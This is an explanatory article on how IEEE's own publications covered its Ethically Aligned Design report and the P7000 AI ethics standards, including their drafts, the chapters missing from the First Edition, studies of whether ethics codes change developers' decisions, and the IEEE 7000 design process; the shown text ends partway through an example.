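# IEEE Spectrum's coverage of Ethically Aligned Design and the IEEE P7000 standards

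## IEEE, its magazine and its AI ethics programme

IEEE, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, is the world's largest professional association of engineers. It formed in 1963, when the American Institute of Electrical Engineers and the Institute of Radio Engineers merged. IEEE's *The Institute*, a reference page on IEEE's member-news publication, gives the membership as more than 460,000 people in 160 countries. The association runs conferences, publishes journals and offers courses. It also issues technical standards, such as the one Wi-Fi is based on, which let equipment from different makers work together.

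In April 2016 IEEE began a programme on the ethics of artificial intelligence and robotics. Its volunteers wrote a long report, *Ethically Aligned Design* (EAD), which went through two public drafts before a First Edition in 2019. Their work also led to the P7000 series of standards projects. The programme belongs to the IEEE Standards Association (IEEE SA), the part of IEEE that develops and publishes standards.

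IEEE also owns IEEE Spectrum, a magazine it has sent to all its members since 1964 and which many people outside the association read. Articles on Spectrum's website about EAD, the P7000 standards or IEEE CertifAIEd are therefore about the work of the magazine's own parent organisation. IEEE CertifAIEd is the scheme under which IEEE SA certifies people and products against its AI ethics criteria. Such articles can still be accurate, and Spectrum has its own editorial staff. The website carries two kinds of article, and how much independence a reader can expect depends on the kind.

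### Spectrum and The Institute

Spectrum is a journalistic magazine. According to IEEE's guide to its magazines, professional writers and editors report, edit and fact-check Spectrum's articles. The magazine's freedom to work this way goes back to a quarrel in 1969. Glenn Zorpette, then Spectrum's executive editor, recounted the quarrel in *When freedom rang* (2014), a column for the magazine's fiftieth anniversary that is also online as *Spectrum Magazine Meet Controversy*.

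In 1969 Spectrum's editor was J.J.G. McCue, a defence laboratory researcher who did the job in the evenings as a volunteer. In April he printed a letter from the Union of Concerned Scientists, then a new group at MIT, attacking the American government's conduct in Vietnam. In June he ran an article in which the Nobel laureate George Wald called the war "shameful and terrible". Many readers wrote in, some demanding McCue's resignation, and one asked his congressman to have McCue tried for treason. McCue printed more angry letters than friendly ones. He pointed out that IEEE's directors, in their 1963 plan for the magazine, had asked for news of political and social interest to the profession, and that nobody could provide that in 1969 without covering controversial subjects.

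IEEE's president found that the association had no policy on the matter, so its Publications Board drafted one. Editors were to make every effort to give differing viewpoints an "adequate and timely" hearing. Subjects had to have some relevance to electrical engineering or to its relationship with the needs of society. Authors had to be responsible or representative spokesmen for the views they expressed, and make clear that they spoke for themselves, not for IEEE. The board applied these rules to all IEEE publications, and Zorpette wrote in 2014 that they were basically still in effect. The rules clearly allow articles about the ethics of AI.

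Zorpette credits this freedom with much of the magazine's success, including about 150 journalism honours in a decade. His examples of hard-hitting work include coverage of failed government IT projects, the Fukushima reactor meltdowns, the botched rebuilding of electricity supplies in Iraq and Afghanistan, and the environmental costs of electric cars. None of these examples is about an IEEE programme or standard. They are evidence that Spectrum's journalists can be tough on governments and industries, but they don't show how the magazine treats its own publisher.

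Until 1972 IEEE drew Spectrum's editors, like McCue, from its senior volunteers. Donald Christiansen took over as editor that year. Alongside its technology journalism, the magazine had a column, "News of the IEEE", that covered governance, elections and membership. Christiansen argued that the two kinds of coverage ideally "should not be attempted in a single publication."

Kathy Pretz, The Institute's editor in chief, opened her column on the episode, *The birth of the Institute* (2014), by observing that a magazine has to publish articles of intense interest to its readers or become irrelevant. Members of an association can reasonably expect its magazine to also cover board decisions, election results and members' achievements, and perhaps to run a column by the top officer. An editor who picks stories for their interest will leave out much of that material, but one who feels obliged to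 print it will lose readers who have no stake in the association.

Christiansen argued for a separate publication for several years before IEEE's board approved one. The Institute first appeared as a four-page insert in Spectrum's December 1976 issue, and the first standalone issue followed in August 1977 under its founding editor, Ellis Rubinstein. Its charter was to report IEEE's news and decisions in a balanced and timely way and to give IEEE's leaders space to address members directly. These two duties conflict somewhat, because leaders writing in that space don't have to be balanced.

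IEEE now describes The Institute as its official member newsletter. Its subjects include IEEE's standards activities and the ethics of engineering, and so cover the AI ethics programme. EAD belongs in the newsletter simply because it is IEEE's work, whereas a Spectrum journalist would need a reason to choose it over other AI news. Most of the coverage may well be in The Institute, and a shortage of articles in Spectrum proper would not by itself suggest that Spectrum's editors had avoided the subject.

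The Institute and Spectrum have since come back together online. At one time The Institute directed readers to a page on IEEE's main website. In December 2013 it was printing its own web address at the foot of the page (The Institute, 2013). A page of the June 2019 issue still linked to that address, so the move to Spectrum's website probably came later. IEEE's reference page on The Institute gives neither a date nor a reason for the move. The Institute is now a section of spectrum.ieee.org, where current and archived issues are free to read, and it also appears four times a year in Spectrum's print edition. It keeps its own name and remit, but Christiansen's separation of the two publications is much less visible than it was on paper.

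Readers who arrive from a search engine or a footnote could mistake the Institute's *Our Shared Future*, an essay about EAD, for Spectrum journalism. It has a spectrum.ieee.org address, and its opening label, "THE INSTITUTE", runs straight into the first sentence. Only the note at the foot identifies its author, Elizabeth Gibbons, as the chair of the committee responsible for the chapter she describes. The essay calls EAD "unique". Anyone who did so would read that as a reporter's conclusion after looking at the alternatives, when it is the opinion of someone who helped to produce it. Gibbons is open about her role, and a participant can explain how a committee reached its choices better than most reporters could, but her praise needs to be read with her position in mind.

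IEEE Spectrum states on its About page, as archived in January 2022, that authors are responsible for the substance of their articles and that articles do not represent official positions of IEEE.

### Two outputs: a report and a set of standards

The ethics programme has changed its name more than once. IEEE announced it in April 2016 as the Global Initiative for Ethical Considerations in the Design of Autonomous Systems. Informal work had begun in late 2015, according to *Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2017), a set of slides by Adam Newman, a senior director at IEEE SA. The programme later became the IEEE Global Initiative on Ethics of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems, or the Global Initiative for short. It uses "autonomous and intelligent systems", often shortened to A/IS, to mean AI, robots and other systems that act with some independence.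 The programme described its aim as getting past both fear and uncritical admiration of these technologies.

IEEE SA set up the Global Initiative under Industry Connections, a scheme in which people from different organisations develop ideas about a fast-changing technology before anyone writes a standard for it. This is why the programme has two outputs. The executive summary of the first draft of *Ethically Aligned Design* lists two goals, a reference work for technologists and recommendations for IEEE standards based on that work.

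EAD is the reference work, a non-binding report that sets out issues and makes recommendations on each. The First Edition carries a notice that its views are those of its authors and do not necessarily reflect IEEE's official policy or position. IEEE therefore published the report under its own name and logo without adopting its contents. Many of the recommendations would be hard to enforce anyway. For example, the chapter that Gibbons describes recommends strategies for the public provision of internet access to everyone. A government might adopt this recommendation, but engineers could not use it to test a product.

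EAD is also not a code of ethics, as John C. Havens noted in *Ethically Aligned Standards* (2017), an article for an IEEE magazine on standards education. IEEE has a separate Code of Ethics, which members have a responsibility to uphold, and it has procedures for reporting violations, hearing cases and imposing sanctions. A member who ignores all of EAD's recommendations does not break any IEEE rule by doing so.

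A standard goes through a more formal process. Someone proposes a project, and IEEE SA's Standards Board approves it. A working group of volunteers then writes a draft, often over several years. A separate group votes on the draft. At least three quarters of that group must return a ballot, and at least three quarters of those who vote yes or no must approve. Voters can attach comments, which the drafters have to answer. The Standards Board then reviews the result, and IEEE SA publishes the standard. EAD's drafts also went out for public comment, but its recommendations did not have to pass a vote of this kind.

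The wording differs too. In an IEEE standard, "shall" marks a requirement that a user has to meet to claim conformity, while "should" marks a recommendation. When an organisation claims to follow a standard, an outsider can therefore check the claim against the text. A report like EAD contains much less to check, so a company that announces its agreement with EAD tells its customers rather little.

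Using a published standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. For example, a hospital buying diagnostic software could write a particular standard into the purchase contract, and the supplier would then have to comply. When IEEE (2021) launched IEEE 7000-2021, the first project in the series to begin, it recommended the standard but did not present it as an obligation.

The "P" in P7000 stands for "project". IEEE SA puts it before the number while a standard is in preparation, then drops it and adds the year on publication. The project IEEE P7000 became the standard IEEE 7000-2021 on 15 September 2021. In a 2017 article, "P7000" refers to a draft that could still change or fail, so any talk of complying with it is premature. "P7000" may mean either the first project or the whole series, whose members have their own numbers and were published at different times, if at all.

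The P7000 series was a departure for IEEE SA, whose other standards mostly deal with whether equipment works, is safe and can connect to other equipment. IEEE called the P7000 projects a "unique addition" to a collection of more than 1,900 standards and projects, because they address issues where technology and ethics meet. IEEE 7000-2021 gives engineers a design process, which includes keeping a trail from the ethical values at stake in a system to the requirements they write for it. The existence of a process is little evidence of the quality of the resulting products, so a journalist who wants to know whether the standard does any good would have to look at what organisations did with it.

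### The articles and their authors

The known articles are few, and their authors stand at different distances from the programme. A staff editor works for the publication. A programme leader writes about work that he or she directed. IEEE marketing employees also write for The Institute, and their job is to interest readers in what IEEE offers. The main pieces on the two publications and on EAD are these:

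- **April 2014, Spectrum:** Pretz, a staff editor, on how The Institute began.
- **October 2014, Spectrum:** Zorpette, a staff editor, on the 1969 dispute and the magazine's freedom to publish.
- **June 2019, The Institute:** Pretz (2019), *Ethically Aligned Design Report Offers Guidelines for AI*, a staff editor's short news item on the First Edition of EAD.
- **Undated, 2019 or later, The Institute:** Gibbons, a programme leader, in *Our Shared Future*, on EAD and sustainable development.

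The two 2014 columns predate the Global Initiative and are relevant only to the magazine's independence. Both pieces about EAD come from The Institute.

The list may well be incomplete. The Institute has been hosted in at least three places on the web, and articles are easily lost in such moves. Some items may also survive only in the quarterly print issues, which a search of Spectrum's website would not cover. Not finding an article on a particular draft or standard is weak evidence that neither publication ran one.

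## 2016 to 2018: the launch and the drafts

IEEE SA opened the Global Initiative to anyone who wanted to take part, as an individual or for an organisation. Konstantinos Karachalios, managing director of IEEE SA, predicted in the April 2016 launch announcement that autonomous systems would transform lives in "unique and beneficial ways". He wanted designers to prioritise ethics because machines were taking on more critical and sensitive tasks. By mid-December the initiative had three approved standards projects and a 136-page draft report.

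### The 2017 article in Spectrum

Spectrum's readers heard about this work from the people in charge of it. In 2017 the magazine republished *IEEE Global Initiative Aims to Advance Ethical Design of AI and Autonomous Systems*, a column from the March issue of IEEE Robotics & Automation Magazine, which the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society publishes for its members. The original was a single page, because the contents page lists the Standards column on page 110 and the next column on page 111 (IEEE Robotics & Automation Magazine, 2017).

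Citations of the column credit Raja Chatila, Kay Firth-Butterfield, John C. Havens and Karachalios. According to an IEEE notice for a webinar in January 2017, Chatila was the Global Initiative's chair, Firth-Butterfield its vice-chair and Havens its executive director, while Karachalios ran the association that had set it up. Chatila was also a past president of the Robotics and Automation Society, whose magazine first published the column. Many of that magazine's readers would have known who he was, but most of Spectrum's much larger readership would have needed the byline and the authors' posts to judge the piece. The Lifeboat Foundation, a group concerned with risks from technology, reposted the opening without a byline.

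The article begins with five examples: learning algorithms collect personal data without people's consent or even their knowledge, the United Nations is discussing autonomous weapons, robots that stimulate emotions are in use with vulnerable people, funders are paying for research on humanoid robots, and AI systems evaluate people. The first example is plainly a harm, but a grant for humanoid robots doesn't obviously hurt anyone, and the UN talks are a response to a danger. The article then says that all this can be seen as a great achievement or as a threat to human freedom and dignity, and it doesn't choose between the two.

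*Ethically Aligned Design*'s main claim is that people will get the full benefit of AI only if it is in line with their moral values and ethical principles. A system therefore has to do people good as well as reach its functional goals and solve technical problems. *Ethically Aligned Design* argues that this will increase people's trust in technology, which AI needs before it can be widely and fruitfully used in daily life.

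This changes what counts as finished work for an engineer. If a company orders software to rank job applicants, the software reaches its functional goal when it ranks them quickly and to specification. The authors think the engineer must also ask whether the ranking is good for the people it affects, including the applicants, who are not the customer.

Good behaviour is less closely tied to trust than it seems. People often trust systems that treat them badly, especially when they can't see what the systems are doing, as in the authors' own example of secret data collection. It is also not clear that wide use is always a good goal, particularly for autonomous weapons.

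This second paragraph is a lightly edited passage from the executive summary of the first draft of EAD, which IEEE published on 13 December 2016. The sentences are almost the same and in the same order, though the article changes trust "between humans and our technology" to trust "for technology". Spectrum's readers were therefore getting part of the report's own introduction instead of a description of the report.

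### The first draft of Ethically Aligned Design

The draft itself is much more specific. More than 100 people contributed, from universities, governments and companies. They worked in eight committees, each of which wrote one section:

- general principles
- embedding values in autonomous systems
- methods for ethical research and design
- the safety of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence
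- personal data
- autonomous weapons
- economic and humanitarian issues
- law

Every section sets out "issues", which are problems or open questions, and follows them with "candidate recommendations". IEEE Standards University, an IEEE education programme, put the total at over eighty. The recommendations were candidates because the committees wanted public comment before settling anything. The first section, *General Principles*, covers both physical machines, such as care robots and driverless cars, and software, such as medical diagnosis systems and chatbots.

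The section on autonomous weapons, one of the article's examples, illustrates the format. Its committee listed eleven issues. The first is that professional codes of conduct often have a loophole, because they hold members to certain values but don't hold what members build to the same values. An engineer might treat colleagues and clients impeccably, design a weapon that picks its own targets, and never break the code. The committee recommended that codes deal properly with work intended to cause harm.

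Another issue is that accountability for what such a weapon does can be lost in several ways. The committee recommended audit trails so that an investigator could establish what happened and who was responsible. It also wanted technical organisations to accept that meaningful human control of weapons is good for society.

An engineer could build an audit trail, but only the professional body that issued a code of ethics can change it. IEEE has such a code, so the volunteers were in effect asking their own publisher to consider changing it. A journalist covering the draft for IEEE's members might have started with that request, since a change would have affected them directly.

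The committee on embedding values also acknowledged difficulties that the article's call for alignment with "our moral values" leaves out. It held that the relevant values are mostly specific to a community and a task rather than universal. A system usually has to satisfy many norms at once, and these may conflict, a problem the committee called "moral overload". The committee wrote that even after designers have identified the right norms for a system's role, it isn't clear how to build them into a computer.

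According to the draft, the programme's mission is to ensure that every technologist is "educated, trained, and empowered" to put ethics first. "Technologist" includes anyone who researches, designs, makes or promotes these systems. The committee on methods found several obstacles that individual engineers can't remove. Degree programmes did not include ethics, companies lacked leaders who were aware of values, staff did not have the power to raise concerns, and no independent organisation reviewed systems. The committee also faulted the technical community for not taking responsibility. On this account, ethics is part of an engineer's job, but engineers depend a good deal on universities and employers to be able to do it.

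### General intelligence and superintelligence

One of the eight committees dealt with AI that did not yet exist. It used the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) for highly capable future systems. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) usually means AI that far surpasses human abilities. The committee thought AGI might change the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolutions did and could bring unprecedented prosperity. Its recommendations were meant to help the AI community work together to make that change a good one.

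The committee's first issue is that unintended behaviour becomes more dangerous as systems become more capable. It measured capability by how well a system can optimise complex objective functions, with how much autonomy and in how many domains. An objective function is the quantity that a system is designed to maximise or minimise. Designers can easily omit something they care about, and the system will then optimise the incomplete version, which is a nuisance when the system is weak.

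The second issue is that safety may be hard to add to such systems after they are built, which is a reason to work on it beforehand. The committee also expected developers to face ethical and technical safety problems that grew more complex as systems gained autonomy. Both concerns are about how engineers should work in the present, although the systems themselves lay in the future.

The article's opening does not mention that IEEE's volunteers were also writing about the dangers of far more capable AI, so a member who knew the programme only from those paragraphs would not have learned about them. All five of the opening's examples were current in 2017, and the trust it discusses is trust in everyday technology. That focus is understandable in a one-page column, and most of the draft was also about nearer-term problems.

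### The second draft

IEEE released the second draft on 12 December 2017. Calvo and Peters write in *Engineers, philosophers and sociologists release ethical design guidelines for future technology* that 250 people on six continents worked on it for a year. According to IEEE's summary of the draft, the programme as a whole had several hundred participants by then.

The new version kept the eight subjects of the first, including AGI, and added five sections by IEEE's count. These covered affective computing (systems that detect, express or influence emotions), policy, classical ethical traditions, mixed reality, and well-being. The first draft had already described the committees that would write new sections. The affective computing section filled a gap, because EAD had no section on emotion-stimulating robots when the 2017 article used them as an example.

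IEEE released both drafts for public comment. For the first, the organisers asked for feedback of less than two pages, with references and practical suggestions, and IEEE promised to publish all of it. IEEE put the comments on the second draft online as *EADv2 Feedback*, and the organisers changed only the fonts and spacing. Anyone could read the criticisms in full and compare them with the next edition. The comments would have been useful to a reporter who wanted views from outside the committees.

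Spectrum's republication probably came too late to bring in comments on the first draft, because they were due by 6 March 2017 and the column was in that month's issue of the robotics magazine. Members who became interested could still comment on the second draft or join a standards working group, which was free and open to all.

### The growth of the standards projects

The Global Initiative launched in April 2016, and the first standards project, P7000, was approved later that year. The IEEE Computer Society sponsored it. In the society's announcement, its executive director, Angela Burgess, said that ethics had an important role in technology's "long term success". This is close to the 2017 article's argument that ethical design helps technology to spread.

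IEEE had approved two more projects by the time the first draft of EAD came out, and project numbers reached at least P7009 by the end of 2017. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020), a survey of how regulators might certify autonomous systems, describes several of the projects. IP-Watch (2017), an intellectual property news service, published the announcement of the project on nudging.

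| Project | Start | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| P7000 | 2016 | A process for addressing ethical concerns during system design |
| P7001 | 2016 | Measurable, testable levels of transparency |
| P7002 | 2016 | A process for protecting personal data in products and services |
| P7006 | 2017 | A personal AI agent whose rules and values the individual controls |
| P7007 | 2017 | Formal definitions of concepts for the ethical design of robots |
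| P7008 | 2017 | Nudging, where a system steers people's behaviour |
| P7009 | 2017 | Fail-safe mechanisms for autonomous and semi-autonomous systems |

P7001 was to define levels of transparency so that an outside assessor could test which level a system reached. P7000 and P7002 were about processes, so an assessor would mainly look at how a company had worked. P7007 was to supply a shared vocabulary that other methods could use.

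Some projects correspond closely to questions in EAD. In 2016, the personal data committee asked whether a person could have "a personalized AI or algorithmic guardian". The next year, the P7006 working group set out to define the technical elements needed to create such an agent and give access to it.

IEEE's summary of the second draft describes both versions of EAD, together with the programme's members, as the inspiration for the P7000 working groups. But P7000, P7001 and P7002 were approved before the first draft was public, and many later projects began before the second. The first draft's wording, that the Global Initiative inspired P7000, is more accurate. The same people were discussing the report and the standards in parallel.

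### Insiders' accounts and outside coverage

By republishing the column, Spectrum gave its readers the programme leaders' own account of their work. The leaders had spent a year building the programme and wanted engineers to join it, so they had little reason to dwell on whether it would work.

Insiders also wrote much of the other early commentary. A co-chair of the general principles committee, who was "delighted" when IEEE launched the programme, wrote *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016), a post on the robotics website Robohub. Calvo and Peters had helped write the second draft. All of them disclosed their involvement.

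Computerworld's *Dear engineers*, a news story on the first draft, is a useful comparison because its writer had no part in the work. It covers the same plan to turn EAD into standards, but adds that organisations would still have to choose to adopt them, which bears on the whole purpose of the programme. Companies might do so if ethical design helped them sell products, or the industry might ignore the question and carry on as before.

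No staff-written article about either draft is known to have appeared in Spectrum or The Institute in these years. A report in The Institute might not have been fully independent. According to a notice in its September 2016 issue, its editorial staff chose the subjects, but major IEEE boards reviewed items "within their purview" before publication. If that rule applied to an article on P7000, the body responsible for IEEE's standards could have seen the text first. Such a review can catch mistakes but may also discourage criticism.

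IEEE Robotics & Automation Magazine, which had first run the column, published a special section in March 2018. Its guest editors (2018) wrote in their introduction that engineers had mixed views on whether ethical frameworks are effective. Some thought such frameworks were relevant from the start of development. Others, including some of the section's contributors, held that "you cannot prejudge ethics". If true, this would be a serious problem for a standard like P7000, which deals with ethical concerns during design.

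## 2019: the First Edition

IEEE published the First Edition of EAD on 25 March 2019, fifteen months after the second draft. It has 291 numbered pages, more than twice as many as the first draft. The recommendations were no longer "candidates", because the text had gone through a review.

The Board of Governors of IEEE SA passed a resolution that "endorses and offers" the report to businesses, governments and the public for consideration. This gives the report more standing than a paper by volunteers would otherwise have, although IEEE kept its notice that the views are the authors' own.

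### Principles and chapters

The first draft had four general principles and the second had five. The First Edition has eight:

- **Human rights:** systems respect, promote and protect internationally recognised rights.
- **Well-being:** makers treat an increase in human well-being as a primary measure of success.
- **Data agency:** people can get at their own data, share it securely and keep control over their identity.
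- **Effectiveness:** makers and operators provide evidence that a system works and is fit for its purpose.
- **Transparency:** it is always possible to discover the basis of a particular decision.
- **Accountability:** a system provides an unambiguous rationale for all its decisions.
- **Awareness of misuse:** makers guard against all potential misuses and risks.
- **Competence:** makers specify the knowledge and skill that safe operation needs, and operators meet that level.

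The First Edition adds the principles of data agency, effectiveness and competence. The last two are close to ordinary engineering, where people already expect evidence that a pacemaker works and training for those who fit it.

Seven of the eight principles use "shall", like the requirements in an IEEE standard, but some would be impossible to meet if taken literally. For example, no maker can guard against every potential misuse, because people keep inventing new ones. The principles are more useful as a guide to the rest of the report. An engineer picks the ones that matter for a product, turns to the chapters on them, and works through the issues and recommendations there. IEEE calls this a simple form of impact assessment.

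The chapters vary a lot in length. The law chapter has 71 pages and the policy chapter has 13. The chapter on methods for ethical research and design, which is probably the closest to an engineer's daily work, has 16.

### The missing chapters

The First Edition has eleven chapters. The first explains how the others fit together, and the other ten continue sections of the second draft. Three of that draft's thirteen subjects no longer have a chapter of their own: artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, autonomous weapons, and extended reality (the new name for mixed reality).

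In the acknowledgements on page 8, IEEE thanks the three committees and explains that it could not include their chapters "for timing reasons". It says the chapters may appear later, in EAD or elsewhere, once they have completed their review and IEEE has accepted them.

A page near the end describes the review. Reviewers considered each chapter's maturity, its consistency with IEEE's policy statements, and IEEE's need to stay neutral in areas where it might later become active. IEEE doesn't connect these criteria to the three missing chapters. They may explain the omissions, but there is no direct evidence that they do. "Timing" could mean that a committee hadn't finished its chapter, or that reviewers were slow to accept a finished one. Weapons would have been an awkward subject for an organisation that wanted to stay neutral, since the first draft had asked technical organisations to take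 a position on human control of them.

Neither of The Institute's two pieces on the First Edition mentions that the chapter on general intelligence is missing. Kathy Pretz's news item refers to both drafts, whose contents pages would have shown the change. Outside organisations also missed it or chose not to raise it. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge studies threats to human survival, including advanced AI, and several of its researchers contributed to EAD. CSER's launch-day notice, *IEEE Ethically Aligned Design published* (2019), names them but doesn't mention the missing chapter.

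### The news item of June 2019

IEEE's *News & Events* page lists press coverage of the programme for March and April 2019. It includes articles in Forbes, Fortune and Politico Europe, and an interview with John Havens on another IEEE site, but nothing from Spectrum. The Institute's item of about 200 words followed in June, on a page with other IEEE news.

Pretz reports who produced the First Edition, who reviewed the drafts and where to download the result. She also reports that the drafts had informed work on governing AI at organisations including the European Commission, the OECD and UNESCO. The only person she quotes is Raja Chatila, the initiative's chair, who said in a news release that the report was "urgently needed" to help policymakers, engineers and companies align systems with "explicitly formulated human values".

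The item doesn't include any of the report's eight principles or recommendations. *IEEE Releases Ethics Guide in Autonomous and Intelligent Systems Design* (2019), published in the magazine of the US National Society of Professional Engineers, lists all eight principles.

Pretz had a second ethics story on the same page, about a new committee of IEEE's board. The committee was working to merge the various ethics codes within IEEE into one, and was to consider a whistleblower programme. Pretz doesn't connect the two stories, but these plans bear on a problem that EAD's volunteers had raised in 2016, that engineers lacked the power to voice ethical concerns at work.

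Pretz writes in the item that "thousands of experts" gave feedback on the drafts, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. IEEE received about 500 pages of feedback, and the governors' resolution refers to "hundreds of comments". Some comments may have come from groups, but these figures are still far from showing thousands of reviewers. CSER more loosely describes a process "involving" thousands of experts. Tech Monitor, a technology news site, used similar wording and attributed the figure to IEEE.

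Other participation figures differ because they count different things. Shortly before the launch, *IEEE Working Group P7003 Standard on Algorithmic Bias*, from the British research institute Horizon, put the number of professionals involved in the initiative at more than 850. The First Edition has more than a thousand participants, whom the governors' resolution credits with developing the report. The IEEE Robotics & Automation Society's *Now Available! Ethically Aligned Design, First Edition!* gives 2,000 as the size of an open community that readers could join to receive a newsletter and an invitation to a private group, so some members may not have written any of EAD. Elizabeth Gibbons also gives more than 2,000, but as the number of participants in the initiative, which shouldn't be read as a count of authors.

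### Gibbons's case for the report

Gibbons's essay in The Institute covers the report's content in much more detail, though it mostly discusses her own chapter, on sustainable development. The essay is undated but probably dates from 2019. She describes the First Edition as already available, so the essay is later than the March 2019 launch, and her figure for participants matches the one in circulation at that time.

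The chapter's premise is that AI must benefit humanity to be ethical. Gibbons writes that her committee could have spent all its discussion time defining what benefits humanity. Instead, it used the United Nations Sustainable Development Goals, 17 goals on matters such as poverty, health and climate that 193 countries adopted in 2015.

Gibbons argues for the goals mainly on the basis of how they were drafted. Over several years, every country had the chance to take part through its government, businesses, youth groups and other organisations. A committee of volunteers would have had far less authority to decide what humanity wants. The goals also include a commitment to "leave no one behind", which she considers important because AI could either widen or narrow the gap between rich and poor countries.

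The committee judged existing plans for AI against the goals and criticized them for not being guided by the world's most important problems. It recommended promoting the technologies most relevant to the goals, such as data analysis for farming, remote medical diagnosis and mapping for emergencies. It also wanted companies to build the goals into their strategies and performance measures.

This is a sensible way to avoid an endless argument, but it leaves the hardest choices open. A farming system might raise harvests and put labourers out of work. The goals cover both hunger and employment, but a developer can't tell from them how much of one to give up for the other. Governments with very different priorities could agree on the goals partly because the goals aren't ranked. Gibbons notes that the chapter also covers AI's effects on workers, but doesn't explain how a design team should settle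 a conflict like this.

She also thinks EAD stands out because it draws on several traditions, including Japanese Shinto and Ubuntu, a southern African philosophy that understands people through their relationships with others. Many earlier sets of AI principles were written for one region. The wider range matters when engineers build systems for people all over the world, because a purely Western account of privacy or autonomy may not suit them. The essay would be more persuasive with an example of a design that Ubuntu or Shinto would change.

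The other reason is that EAD was "bottom-up". Anyone could join a committee, and the committees chose their own topics. Gibbons writes that her committee attracted businesspeople, academics, robotics engineers and development workers who wanted to give ethical guidance on AI and development. The committees on weapons and general intelligence also chose their topics, but IEEE still had to accept their chapters before publication.

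### Does written guidance change what engineers do?

Gibbons writes that the whole effort was "predicated on the hope" that everyone who produces these systems will be motivated to do so ethically, and she wants the report to inspire them. A few months before the launch, three researchers had run an experiment to test whether a similar document could do that.

The document was the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the world's largest computing society. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, recruited 63 undergraduates from a software engineering course and 105 American developers with at least five years' experience. Participants imagined that they had just joined a company as its lead developer. The researchers told about half of them, chosen at random, that the company's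 culture was based on strong ethical standards. They told the others that it was based on the ACM code, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text.

Everyone then read 11 scenarios, most of them based on questions that developers had posted online, and in each chose between two actions or answered that they were unsure. In one scenario, the choice was between staying late at the office and downloading data to a personal hard drive to work at home. Of the students who saw the code, 27 out of 29 chose to stay late, as did 32 out of 34 of those who didn't see it.

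The researchers found no statistically significant difference in any scenario, for students or professionals. The headline of NC State's press release, *Code of Ethics Doesn’t Influence Decisions of Software Developers* (2018), is stronger than this result supports, because the groups were so small that the study could have missed a moderate effect. In one scenario about intellectual property, 35 of the 49 professionals with the code (71%) chose the first option, compared with 28 of the 56 without it (50%). This difference wasn't significant after the researchers corrected for running many tests. It could be chance, or a real effect that a larger study would confirm.

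The comparison group had also heard that ethics mattered to the company, so the experiment measured what the code adds to a general reminder. Participants reported what they would do at an imaginary company, where refusing an instruction had no consequences for them.

A more encouraging side result came from a scenario resembling the Volkswagen scandal, in which the carmaker's software detected emissions tests and cut pollution only while they lasted. None of the 19 students who mentioned recognising the story was willing to write such software. Students who didn't mention it were significantly more willing. The researchers suggest that well-known cases may influence developers more than a code of ethics does. But knowledge of the Volkswagen case wasn't randomly assigned, and students who follow such news may simply care more about ethics.

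Research in other professions is mixed. McNamara and colleagues cite six studies in which people made fewer unethical decisions when they had a code of ethics, and two that found no significant effect. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) cites several other studies to argue that guidelines alone don't affect professionals' decisions.

Vakkuri, Kemell and Abrahamsson (2019) required five teams of students at a Finnish university to follow a nine-step procedure for ethical decisions while designing a prototype. The teams disliked the procedure and cared more about whether their product was useful. But they did discuss ethical issues, and following the steps left a written record of their decisions and reasons. The procedure didn't make anyone accountable. Some teams passed responsibility to the end user, and others argued that a prototype didn't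 require any. The researchers concluded that commitment produced by outside pressure brings immediate results but ends when the pressure does. The study can't establish much, because it had only five student teams and no comparison group, but the results fit what one would expect from people doing a compulsory exercise.

Pressure at work can also make it harder to act ethically. In *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025), a survey of software workers, 14 of the 22 people who put deadlines first reported that this interfered with ethical considerations, as did 14 of the 25 who put investors' expectations first. These are small groups describing their own experience, but an engineer in that position may agree with all of EAD's principles and still have no time to act on them.

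EAD's defenders can reply that it never relied on individual engineers alone. IEEE intended the principles both to guide behaviour and to "inform standards and policy making", and the long chapter on law is plainly not for programmers. By the launch, the initiative had inspired fourteen standards projects and a certification programme, and the European Commission's expert group on AI had named EAD as a major source for its draft ethics guidelines. *Ethics in the Software Development Process* (2020) gives a further reason to look beyond the individual by pointing out that some ethical questions, such as whether a company should build a product at all, are business decisions that a developer usually doesn't make.

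The reply is a good defence of EAD as a whole, because an experiment like the one on the ACM code could not detect an effect that reached engineers through a law or a purchasing contract. It is a weaker defence of Gibbons's hope that the report will inspire people. The European guidelines that EAD influenced were also voluntary, so companies could still decide whether their engineers would work any differently.

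## 2020 to 2026: standards, courses and certificates

In 2020 IEEE SA began publishing the standards that had grown out of the Global Initiative. They describe how engineers should work in much more detail than EAD does. IEEE 7010-2020 recommends ways to measure a system's effects on human well-being. IEEE 7000-2021 followed in September 2021. IEEE SA's *Autonomous and Intelligent Systems (AIS)* lists other published standards on transparency, algorithmic bias and employers' handling of data. IEEE also started selling courses and certificates in AI ethics, and the known articles in The Institute from these years are about those courses and certificates.

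### How IEEE 7000-2021 works

IEEE 7000-2021, which is 79 pages long, gives engineers a procedure for finding out which values matter to the people a system will affect, and for building the system accordingly. It doesn't specify which values a product has to respect. Sarah Spiekermann, a professor in Vienna who was vice-chair of the working group, outlines the procedure's four main processes, plus one for keeping the work transparent, in Technology and Society's *What to Expect From IEEE 7000* (2022).

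In March 2019, Ernest Quintana, who was 78 and had chronic lung disease, went into a hospital in Fremont, California, unable to breathe. After he moved to intensive care, a robot with a video screen rolled into his room, and a doctor on the screen told him he would die within days. He was hard of hearing in one ear and the robot couldn't get to the other side of the bed, so a relative had to repeat the news. His daughter said that a human being should deliver news like that.

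The case comes from In Compliance Magazine's *Incorporating Ethical Considerations into the Design Process*, which recommends the standard but doesn't apply its steps to the robot. A hospital team applying them might have proceeded like this.

**Context.** The team writes a "concept of operations", which describes what the system is for, who will use it and where. "Remote consultations" would be too vague, because it covers everything from a change of prescription to a terminal prognosis. The team should also visit the ward, where it would find beds that a robot can approach from only one side and patients who don't hear well.

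*Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2022) gives an example of why visits matter. Students in Vienna analysed a system for tracking older customers inside a fashion shop. One group first read a list of accepted values that included privacy, and named privacy as the main ethical challenge. Another group skipped the list and talked to customers in the shop, who cared most about getting help on the spot.

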